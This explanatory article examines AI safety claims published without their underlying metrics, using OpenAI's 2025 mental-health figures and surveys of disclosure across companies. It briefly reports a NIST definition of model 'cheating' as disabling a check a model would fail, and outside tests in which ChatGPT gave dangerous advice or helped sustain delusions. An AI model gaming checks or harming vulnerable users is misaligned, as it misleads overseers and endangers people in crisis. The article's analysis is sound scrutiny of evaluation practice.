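# AI safety claims without published metrics: why companies withhold evaluation data and how third parties can vouch for it

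## What does it mean to make a safety claim without publishing the measurement behind it?

AI companies regularly make safety claims, which are public statements about how harmful their systems are and how well their safeguards work. These claims appear in blog posts and in the technical documents that accompany new models. Many give a figure without the measurement that produced it. For example, a company might write, "After our latest update, harmful replies fell by 70%."

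To check that sentence, a reader would need to know what the company counted as a harmful reply. It might have counted only instructions for building a weapon, or also a careless answer to someone in distress. The reader would also need to know whether the figure covers all replies, only conversations that a filter had already flagged, or prompts that staff wrote as a test. Every grader, whether a person or a program, makes mistakes in sorting replies into harmful and harmless, so the reader needs the grader's error rates. The number of replies matters too, because a drop from ten harmful replies to three is a fall of 70% that chance alone could plausibly explain. Finally, the reader needs to know the baseline, which might be last month's model or a version with its safeguards switched off.

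*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns questions like these into 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological risk. The criteria include reporting the number of test items, how the grader works, the uncertainty of the result, a point of comparison and at least one example item with its answer. They cover only the quality of the reporting, so a company could meet all of them while describing a poor test, but readers would then have enough information to notice.

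### Four things a company can publish or withhold

The measurement behind a safety claim has four separable components, and a company can publish any of them without the others.

| Component | What it might be for the invented claim | What an outsider could do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Metric definition: the rule that fixes what counts, over which population and by which grader | "A reply is harmful if it encourages a user to stop taking prescribed medicine; a language model grades all English replies from one week" | Judge whether the rule captures the harm |
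| Metric value: the resulting number, with its uncertainty | "0.10% of replies before the update and 0.03% after, each within 0.01 percentage points" | See the size of the change, without knowing what "harmful" means |
| Test items: the individual prompts or tasks, with their grading rules | 500 prompts about medicines, with a marking guide | Put them to the public model and score the answers |
| Raw user data | The conversations that the company graded | Count harmful replies under a different rule |

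The invented sentence gives only part of the metric value, the ratio between two rates. A product whose rate fell from 10% to 3% is very different from one whose rate fell from 0.001% to 0.0003%, though both rates fell by 70%.

Separating these components matters because a reason for secrecy usually applies to only one of them. Privacy is a good reason to withhold users' conversations, but not the rule the company used to label them. The worry that a test will leak into training data applies to the test items. The components can overlap. When a claim is based on live use, the graded items are users' own conversations, so the company can't publish them without publishing user data. A very detailed grading rule can also reveal part of a test. Still, a company that cites privacy and publishes only "70%" has withheld more than privacy requires.

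A precise definition is useful by itself. In *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM Research, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) argued that suppliers of AI services should not choose their own metrics and testing conditions, because they may choose ones that make the service look good. They thought precise, standard definitions would let customers reproduce the results and might spare the industry the burden of third-party testing. This is plausible for a test that a customer can rerun, but it does not work for a figure on live use, because only the company has the conversations.

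### Claims about prevalence and claims about efficacy

A claim about harm prevalence gives the share of users, conversations or messages in live use that show a defined harm or a sign of it. The choice of unit can greatly change the figure. If 1,000 users each receive 100 replies in a week, and ten of those users get one harmful reply each, the company can truthfully report a rate of 1% (of users) or 0.01% (of replies).

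The invented sentence is a claim about mitigation efficacy, meaning how much a safeguard or model update reduces a defined bad outcome relative to a baseline. A company can measure this in live use by comparing the weeks before and after an update. This comparison uses real replies, but the users, their topics and the company's detection methods may also have changed in that time. The company can instead give the old and new models the same set of constructed prompts. This keeps the questions fixed but is less realistic, since testers often select prompts on which models are likely to fail. A 70% improvement on such prompts could correspond to a larger or smaller improvement in ordinary use, or to none. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports both kinds of figures and warns that error rates on its hard tests do not represent average traffic.

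### What the grader's errors do to the figure

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so an automated grader often sorts them. The grader is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against a written rubric. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance deals mainly with tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how models tend to behave, which are the kinds that would support the invented sentence.

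A grader that most people would call accurate can still greatly overstate how often a model gives harmful replies. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% (it catches 90% of harmful replies) and a specificity of 99% (it passes 99% of harmless ones). In 100,000 replies, it will flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The company would report a rate of about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the true rate of 0.1%.

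*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) gives 0.001, or one in 1,000. In practice, the company has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample of replies with trusted labels. An outsider who has only the reported rate cannot make the conversion.

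Adjusting for a classifier's errors can change an estimate substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) made this adjustment to estimates from 2,977 UK police incident logs. The adjustment lowered the estimated share of logs with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%, a 70% reduction.

Graders can also err in a company's favor. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated judge of AI agents that handle transactions missed most of the defects. If a judge of that quality reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56% under the paper's assumptions. If it reports none, no formula can recover the true rate, and only independent human labels will help.

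These errors don't necessarily cancel out when a company compares results from before and after a change. In the worked example, if harmful replies really fall by 70%, from 100 to 30, flagged replies drop only from 1,089 to about 1,027, because nearly all of them are false alarms. The company sees an improvement of 6%. If harmful replies instead stay at 100, but the new model writes in a style that triggers fewer false alarms, the grader might wrongly flag 0.24% of harmless replies, down from 1%. Flagged replies then drop from 1,089 to about 330, and the company can announce a 70% fall in good faith even though users receive as many harmful replies as before.

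In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found a distortion of this type in real data. Six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, under prompts that applied varying amounts of pressure, and an automatic pipeline labelled whether each answer was an unsupported assertion. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, the pipeline scored 0.916 on F1, a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt condition to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, the pipeline measured a difference of 9.3 percentage points between two of the prompts, while a reference grader measured a difference of 2.3 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

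The reference grader was itself a language model, so the study doesn't show which of the two graders was right. The individual false-positive rates are rough estimates because each condition had only 48 answers. The matched comparison is more reliable. The algebra behind it holds for any two groups of replies, including those from before and after a safety update, so a single overall accuracy score for a grader is not enough to support a claimed reduction.

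### System cards, contamination and evaluation integrity

Developers report many of their test results in a system card, a document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards at release. ("Model card" and "model report" mean nearly the same thing.) Because the card normally comes out with the model, most of its results are from constructed tests. Figures on live use have to come later and are often published elsewhere.

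Constructed tests are useful only while they keep their evaluation integrity, meaning that they still measure what they were designed to measure because nobody has trained or tuned the system on them. The usual threat is contamination, in which test items, their answers or close variants get into the training data or are available to the system during the test, and the model scores well by recalling or looking up answers. If a company tuned its new model on the same prompts it later used to measure the update, harmful replies might fall by 70% on those prompts and hardly at all elsewhere.

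The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping test questions or answers private, which lowers the risk. For this reason, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, launched a programme in July 2026 that tests volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment. A model can still cheat on a test that it has never seen. NIST uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a gap between a task's purpose and its implementation, for instance by disabling a check that the model would otherwise fail.

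In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

### Who is able to check

Verifiability is the degree to which someone outside the company can establish whether a claim is true, and it depends on who that person is. A member of the public has only the invented sentence. A business customer can look through the replies its own staff received, which may not resemble everyone else's. Researchers could rerun a published test on the new model, but they cannot reproduce the baseline if the company has retired the old one. McCaslin and colleagues note that even a very detailed report may not allow replication when the tests involved private versions of a model. A regulator may have the legal power to demand internal records. An assurance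 provider is an outside body that examines the company's non-public evidence and states a conclusion on which others can rely, but it sees only what the company or the law allows.

A regulator or an assurance provider may therefore be able to check a claim about live use when nobody else can. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for evaluation reports in which developers would state which audiences received which results and when, what limited publication, and how they deal with the risk that some results are never published.

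This general problem dates to April 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* how AI developers could make claims that others can verify. The authors came from AI companies, universities and policy institutes. They called a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to be proved false and if people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely it is to be true. This standard is lower than proof, but they complained that developers' claims were often too vague to meet it with the information publicly available. Their sample questions came from people with unequal access: a user with sensitive documents to translate, a regulator tracing the cause of a self-driving car accident, an academic without industry's computing power, and a developer wondering whether a rival cuts corners.

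They took a scheme from safety engineering in which evidence supports a claim only through an explicit argument. For the invented sentence, the evidence is the set of graded replies, and the argument is the reasons to believe that the grades track real harm and that the periods before and after the update are comparable. A company that publishes only the sentence withholds both the evidence and the argument, even though most of the argument (the metric definition, the error rates, the baseline) contains no user-written text.

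Brundage and colleagues recommended ten mechanisms, including secure hardware and rewards for people who find flaws. The mechanism most relevant to unpublished measurements is third-party auditing, in which auditors get privileged and secure access to a developer's private information and assess whether the developer's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have justifiable concerns about commercial secrets, personal information and misuse, and objected only where those concerns lead developers to evade scrutiny. Later proposals for frontier AI auditing develop the same idea.

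Two years earlier, Arnold and colleagues had instead leaned toward having suppliers vouch for their own products. Their model was the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier tests its own product and vouches for the result. US rules accept this for many consumer goods but require an approved laboratory to test products for children. Arnold and colleagues feared that compulsory outside validation could stifle a young industry if it came while the requirements were still immature. Brundage and colleagues had no finished alternative to offer. They acknowledged that the field had not yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, and they left open who would pay for the audits.

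## What can a reader check in OpenAI's mental-health figures?

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published a blog post estimating how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis and how much better the chatbot had become at replying to them. A short addendum to the system card for GPT-5, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time, gave some of the test scores. Both documents concern an update to ChatGPT's default model that OpenAI released on 3 October after working with more than 170 clinicians. They are a useful example because they contain claims about both prevalence and efficacy, and a reader can check some of the numbers against one another.

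### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, respectively.

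OpenAI notes that the three groups overlap, so a reader can't add them up. The share of users in at least one group must lie between 0.15% (1.2 million people), if the overlap is as large as possible, and 0.37% (about 3 million), if there is none.

OpenAI also gave shares of messages: 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for emotional attachment. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. Because the definitions differ, readers cannot combine the two figures to work out how many such messages an affected user sends.

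All of these figures are about what users write, not how often ChatGPT replied badly or whether it caused or worsened anyone's distress. OpenAI did not state which weeks or languages the estimates cover, how many conversations it analysed, or the margin of error.

### Why the prevalence figures depend on error rates

In a footnote, OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms in order to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI does not give its system's precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe) or recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system flags).

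This example uses invented error rates to show how much sensitivity and specificity matter. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million users, 700 show signs, and the system catches 630 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,300. In total it flags 1,629 users, or 0.163%, which is more than twice the true share. Only 39% of those flags are correct.

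With these error rates, the standard correction for a grader's mistakes, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, turns 0.163% back into 0.07%.

OpenAI calls its figures "current best estimates" but does not say whether it corrected them in this way. If 0.07% is the uncorrected share of users that the system flagged, the true share could be much lower or higher:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share if the system flagged 0.07% | People among 800 million users |
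|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.95% | 0.022% | about 180,000 |
| 90% | 99.99% | 0.067% | about 530,000 |
| 50% | 99.99% | 0.120% | about 960,000 |

In all three rows, the system classifies more than 99.9% of users correctly, but the highest estimate is more than five times the lowest.

It also matters whether the system judges messages, conversations or users. Even a system that wrongly flags only one harmless message in 10,000 will, if its errors are independent, wrongly flag about 1% of users who send 100 harmless messages in a week, which is 14 times the published figure. OpenAI's system must therefore be far more precise than this or have a second step that removes false alarms. OpenAI does not describe such a step in its post.

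Measuring sensitivity takes a lot of work because the cases are so rare. At a true prevalence of 0.07%, clinicians would have to review conversations from 100,000 randomly chosen users to find about 70 real cases. An assurance provider could draw and label such a sample without publishing the conversations. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers and that its estimates may change materially.

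### Three measurements of the improvement

The post's main claim is that replies falling short of OpenAI's "desired behavior" became 65% to 80% less common in live traffic. OpenAI also asked clinicians to rate replies to challenging conversations and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 such conversations in each area.

| Area | Live traffic: fall in undesired replies | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies | Automated tests: compliant replies | Automated tests: fall in failures |
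|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | about 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | about 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | about 94% |

A reader can calculate the last column from the compliance rates. If compliance rises from 27% to 92%, failures drop from 73% to 8%, a fall of 89%.

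For emotional reliance, the measured improvement ranges from 42% to 94%. All three results could be correct, because they compare different models on different conversations. The live-traffic and automated results use the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI released on 15 August 2025 as the baseline, while the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians found the smallest gain in every area, although the gain over the older model should be larger if ChatGPT had been improving steadily. Perhaps the August version of GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did. The clinicians may also have been stricter than the automated graders, or seen harder conversations. Automated scores for GPT-4o or clinicians' ratings of the August model would help to explain the gap, but OpenAI published neither.

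OpenAI gave no absolute rates for the live-traffic results. Suppose each of the 1.2 million people with suicidal indicators receives one reply that matters each week. If the 65% fall took the share of inadequate replies from 20% to 7%, 84,000 people would still receive an inadequate reply each week. If it took the share from 2% to 0.7%, 8,400 would. A reader also can't tell how bad the remaining replies are, because OpenAI counts replies that "do not fully comply" with its guidelines, which could include both dangerous advice and a kind reply that leaves out a helpline number.

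OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to "additional safeguards and the improved model". The company had also begun rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models and expanded access to crisis hotlines, so readers can't tell how much of the fall came from the new model.

The automated tests may exaggerate the improvement because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other. If the test includes only prompts that the old model failed, the old model will fail all of them and the new one only 10%. The failure rate then appears to fall by 90%, although neither model is better. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect here is probably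 smaller, but an outsider can't estimate its size. OpenAI's warning about the error rates on these tests should therefore also apply to the size of the improvement.

### Checking the post against the system cards

The addendum reports a metric called "not_unsafe", the share of replies in which a language-model grader finds no content that OpenAI's policy disallows. Its scores for mental health (0.273 to 0.926) and emotional reliance (0.507 to 0.976) match the automated scores in the post, apart from rounding. So the post's phrase "compliant with our desired behavior" seems to mean that a reply broke no rule, which is a lower standard than being a good reply to someone in crisis. The blogger thezvi made a similar point in *GPT 5.5* about the mental-health tests of a later model.

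The self-harm scores in OpenAI's post don't match those in the addendum. In the post, compliance rises from 77% to 91%. The addendum has two self-harm tests, on which the August model scored 0.874 and 0.805. Both scores are above 77%, so no average of them could produce that figure. OpenAI must have used a different test or scoring method for the post, and it did not explain which. Failures fell by about 47% and 44% on the addendum's tests, compared with 61% in the post.

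Sixteen days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave new scores for the same two models:

| Test | August and October models, as scored in October 2025 | The same models, as scored in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 and 0.926 | 0.251 and 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 and 0.976 | 0.688 and 0.986 |
| Self-harm (intent) | 0.874 and 0.933 | 0.893 and 0.893 |
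| Self-harm (instructions) | 0.805 and 0.890 | 0.858 and 0.943 |

When OpenAI repeated the measurement, failures still fell by more than 90% on mental health and emotional reliance, but the gain on the test of self-harm intent disappeared. In the November card, OpenAI did not explain why the results differed, though it had warned in October that the tests were new and might change. Without the test items or the grader, a reader can't tell whether the company changed the conversations or the grading, or whether the scores vary this much from one run to the next.

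The November card also shows that the improvement did not extend to every version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons for longer before it replies, scored 0.466 on mental health, about half that of the updated default model. Rerouting sensitive conversations may have protected GPT-5 Thinking's users, but OpenAI gave no figures on how often this worked.

### What the clinicians' ratings can support

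Clinicians rated the replies, so their results depend less on OpenAI's automated graders. More than 170 members of OpenAI's network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists took part. According to OpenAI, each did one or more of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating their safety and giving general advice. Some clinicians may therefore have helped to define good replies and then rated the model against that standard. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply.

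The statistical strength of these results depends on the share of GPT-4o's replies that clinicians disapproved of, which OpenAI did not publish. The three sample sizes add up to 1,814, which fits the "more than 1,800" replies that the clinicians reviewed, so each sample size probably includes the replies of all the models. If half of the 677 replies on psychosis and mania came from GPT-4o and half from the new model, and clinicians disapproved of 50% of GPT-4o's replies, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% improvement runs from roughly 26% to 50%. If they disapproved of only 10%, the interval runs from a 64% improvement to a slight worsening, and chance could explain the result. The higher rate is more likely because the conversations were chosen to be challenging.

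OpenAI did disclose that pairs of experts reached the same verdict on 71–77% of replies, which it called "fair" reliability. How good this is also depends on the share of replies that clinicians call undesired, which OpenAI did not publish. If that share is 50%, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If the share is 20%, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% is only slightly better than chance.

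Disagreement between raters could also explain part of the gap between the clinicians' results and the live-traffic results. Suppose each clinician mislabels 15% of replies at random. Two clinicians would then agree on about 74% of replies. If the true share of undesired replies fell by 65%, from 50% to 17.5%, the clinicians would label 50% of the old replies and about 27% of the new ones as undesired. Their ratings would show a fall of about 45%, within the range OpenAI reported. The clinicians' lower figures are therefore compatible with the headline claim, though they don't confirm it.

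### What OpenAI published and what it kept back

Sorting the October documents into the four components of a measurement shows where the gaps are:

| Component | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Metric definition | The names of the categories, with short descriptions | The detailed guidelines (which OpenAI calls "taxonomies") and the graders' instructions |
| Metric value | Prevalence estimates, relative falls, test scores, clinicians' sample sizes and agreement | Absolute rates of undesired replies in live traffic, classifier error rates, margins of error |
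| Test items | Two example replies, with the user messages before them | The rest of the test conversations |
| Raw user data | None | The conversations behind the live-traffic figures |

Privacy may justify withholding the raw conversations and some of the test items, since OpenAI describes the items as representative of challenging examples from real use. But privacy doesn't explain why the company withheld its error rates or guidelines. The software developer Willison complained that the November card had "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the category names.

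### What critics said

The best-known criticism came from Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021. On 14 October 2025, two weeks before the post, chief executive Sam Altman had said that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental-health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler replied in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted in shortened form as *Moral hazard*, that if OpenAI really believed it was ready, "it should prove it". He called the new statistics a small step but objected that they lacked historical comparisons to show whether things had improved. He asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

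Adler is right about prevalence, because OpenAI gave no earlier figures for it. His objection is weaker for the model's replies, which OpenAI did compare with those of the August model and GPT-4o. Past prevalence figures alone wouldn't show whether ChatGPT was harming people, since the share of users in distress could also rise if more people already in distress started using it. A regular report would also need the absolute rate of bad replies, measured the same way each time.

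In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's earlier warning that companies tend to publish information suggesting they are "on top of mental health impacts". This is a reason to treat the choice of figures with caution, even if each figure is accurate.

Three former US consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), said OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories and left out others, such as substance abuse, and had described its method in too little detail. They also criticised the company for not committing to regular updates and for warning that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. They asked how independent the clinicians were, especially if their advice conflicted with the company's commercial goals.

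OpenAI's post answers part of this criticism. The company says it began with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and that its suicide-prevention work already covered the most acute form of depression. It adds that clinicians validated this focus. It gives no similar reason for leaving out substance abuse. The Georgetown piece also suggests that clinicians only evaluated the model afterwards, but OpenAI says they also wrote ideal replies. The criticisms about method and regular updates still stand. OpenAI promised to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to its standard tests of new models, but it made no such promise about prevalence.

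Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his boyfriend works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, doubted that one of the two example replies was a good way to reduce someone's dependence on a chatbot. In the example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT encourages the user to connect with others, but ends by asking what makes their conversations "feel easier or better than talking to people". OpenAI presented the reply as an example of its improvement, so the reply presumably counts as desirable. A reader who shares the columnist's doubts has reason to question what the 80% improvement in emotional reliance means.

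### What OpenAI has published since

Platformer hoped for updated figures within six months to a year, but the October 2025 estimates still seem to be OpenAI's latest on prevalence. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had grown to more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many show signs of distress.

Most of OpenAI's newer information about live traffic lacks numbers. In the November 2025 card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.1 Instant with the October model in small live experiments, which it said had "wide error bars". The new model seemed slightly better on mental health, slightly worse on emotional reliance and about the same on self-harm, all with low statistical confidence. In automated tests, by contrast, it was slightly worse on mental health. OpenAI did not publish the rates from the live experiments or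 the widths of the error bars.

OpenAI also changed its tests in March 2026, when it introduced evaluations in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies over a long conversation. Earlier tests had checked only the final reply in a fixed conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines the new score as the share of all the model's messages that break no policy. The new tests are more realistic, but this way of counting can make a failure look small. A model that gives one harmful reply in a conversation with 20 replies still scores 95% for it.

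GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.999 on mental health, 0.963 on emotional reliance and 0.913 on self-harm. The October 2025 model is not in the table, so nobody can use these scores to tell whether ChatGPT has improved since then. Scores for the same model also changed between cards, with GPT-5.2 Instant scoring 0.920 on self-harm in March and 0.976 in May. OpenAI attributes such differences to later versions of the models and to variation in the tests.

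In the same month, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) made new claims about how well the company's safeguards work. One safeguard gives ChatGPT short notes about warning signs from a user's earlier conversations. The company reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In long single conversations, the improvements were 50% and 16%, respectively.

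These figures come from internal tests, and OpenAI gave no starting rates. If "improved by 50%" is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30%, which would reduce unsafe ones by an eighth, or from 60% to 90%, which would reduce them by three quarters. The October post, however, gave compliance scores before and after the update, so readers could calculate the reduction.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time.

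### Whether outsiders have tested the claim

No outside group appears to have tested the 65–80% claim, which would require access to ChatGPT's live traffic from before and after the update. Outsiders have tested how ChatGPT replies to people who seem to be in crisis, with mixed results. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* describes a test by King's College London and the UK's Association of Clinical Psychologists. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist played patients with various conditions, and the free version of ChatGPT sometimes gave them dangerous advice. Serious failures still happened, but a handful of role-played conversations is too few to measure how often, and some failures would remain even after a large fall in undesired replies.

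The New York Times reported more favourable evidence from an MIT lab that had previously worked with OpenAI. The lab found that the newer model did significantly better in conversations that simulated mental-health crises. This finding supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT improved, but it doesn't establish how much it improved in live use.

Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* recounts that the newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Mental-health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because the 0.07% figure counts only people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and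 a person can be vulnerable for years without showing such signs to a chatbot.

Researchers have also begun to collect conversations directly from users. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people, which found that users and chatbots both contribute to delusions and that the chatbot can help sustain them over time. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supplied some of these conversations, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes linked to chatbots. Unlike OpenAI's percentages, these records show how harmful conversations develop. But people chose to submit them because something had gone wrong, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common such conversations are among ChatGPT's users.

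## How much of the evidence do AI safety reports usually disclose?

OpenAI left a lot out of its mental-health figures, but most AI companies publish even less about how well their safeguards work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and other products. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had disclosed a test of whether their safeguards worked. None of the 13 had released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat such a test.

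### What 13 companies disclosed

The index covers 100 kinds of information, from the sources of a company's training data to its policy on whistleblowers, and gives the company one point for each kind it discloses. Wan and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of about May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Seven companies wrote reports about themselves for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 89.4% of them, and settled the rest by discussion.

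The companies could then respond to their draft scores, and their responses raised the scores by almost 10 points on average. A reader who had only the documents that came with each model would probably have found less than the final scores suggest. Even after this increase, the average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The items on testing show where disclosure stops:

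| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlaps with the test data | 0 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| Tests of the model's risks, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating a risk test | 1 |
| A list of the safeguards it trained into the model | 8 |
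| A test of how well those safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating a safeguard test | 0 |

Nearly every company published tests of what its model could do, but only four, fewer than a third, published tests of the harm it might cause. Google was not one of the four because the index counts only results released with the model. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

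A company can earn the point for a risk test even if the test is poor, so four is an upper bound. Only IBM gave outsiders the means to repeat a risk test. This shows that a company can disclose this much, but IBM may give up less by publishing its tests than the developer of a far larger model would. IBM sells mainly to other businesses and estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million.

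The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 is weak evidence for Wan and colleagues' conclusion that transparency has deteriorated. They kept only nine of the 100 items unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, made several of the others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Individual cases are better evidence of a decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 the computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

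### Reports on social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models but a narrower set of topics. The researchers checked 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 183 later sources, most by outsiders, for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. On each topic, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with an unclear method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

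Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, while outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62. Meta had the highest average of the 16 developers in the main results, at 1.18, which is slightly above the score for a vague mention of every topic. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51.

Part of the gap between developers and outsiders comes from how the researchers built their sample. A developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on the seven topics, so an outside study was unlikely to score zero on the topic it was found under. The scores fairly describe what a reader will find in each kind of document, but they exaggerate how much more careful outsiders are.

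Comparing reports from the same company avoids this problem. Meta's reports on its first two Llama models scored 3 on bias, but its April 2025 report on Llama 4 scored 1. Google's score fell from 3 for PaLM 2 in 2023 to 1 for Gemini 2.5. Reuel and colleagues also conducted anonymous interviews with people who worked for developers, and one employee of a for-profit company said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay".

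Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing public models for bias or harmful content. But they can't work out how many moderators a company employs, how much energy it uses, or its figures on live traffic unless the company discloses the underlying data.

### Why surveys disagree

There are similar gaps in disclosure for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or generating invoices. A Cambridge-led team examined 30 leading agents and found that the developers of only four had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. A developer might have tested the agent's underlying model, but those tests may not cover what happens once the model can act on a user's accounts.

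For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that developers often give only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content". They frequently leave out how they tested the model, what failures they saw and what kinds of attack weaken its safeguards. Popular models were documented no more thoroughly than obscure ones, so demand from users doesn't seem to be pushing companies to disclose. Thoroughness depended far more on who developed the model.

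The results also depend on what a survey counts as disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) used language models to score how complete the public documentation was for 50 AI models. xAI scored about 80%, among the best results. Wan and colleagues' index had given the same company 14 points out of 100, with none for risks or for safeguards built into the model. Some of this difference may reflect a real change in disclosure, because the Atlas included Grok 4.1 and the index covered the older Grok 3. But an automated grader that checks whether certain information is present may also accept a paragraph that an expert would reject as too vague.

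### Results without an explanation

A company can publish its test results without explaining why they mean its model is safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, argued this in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on whether their models could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

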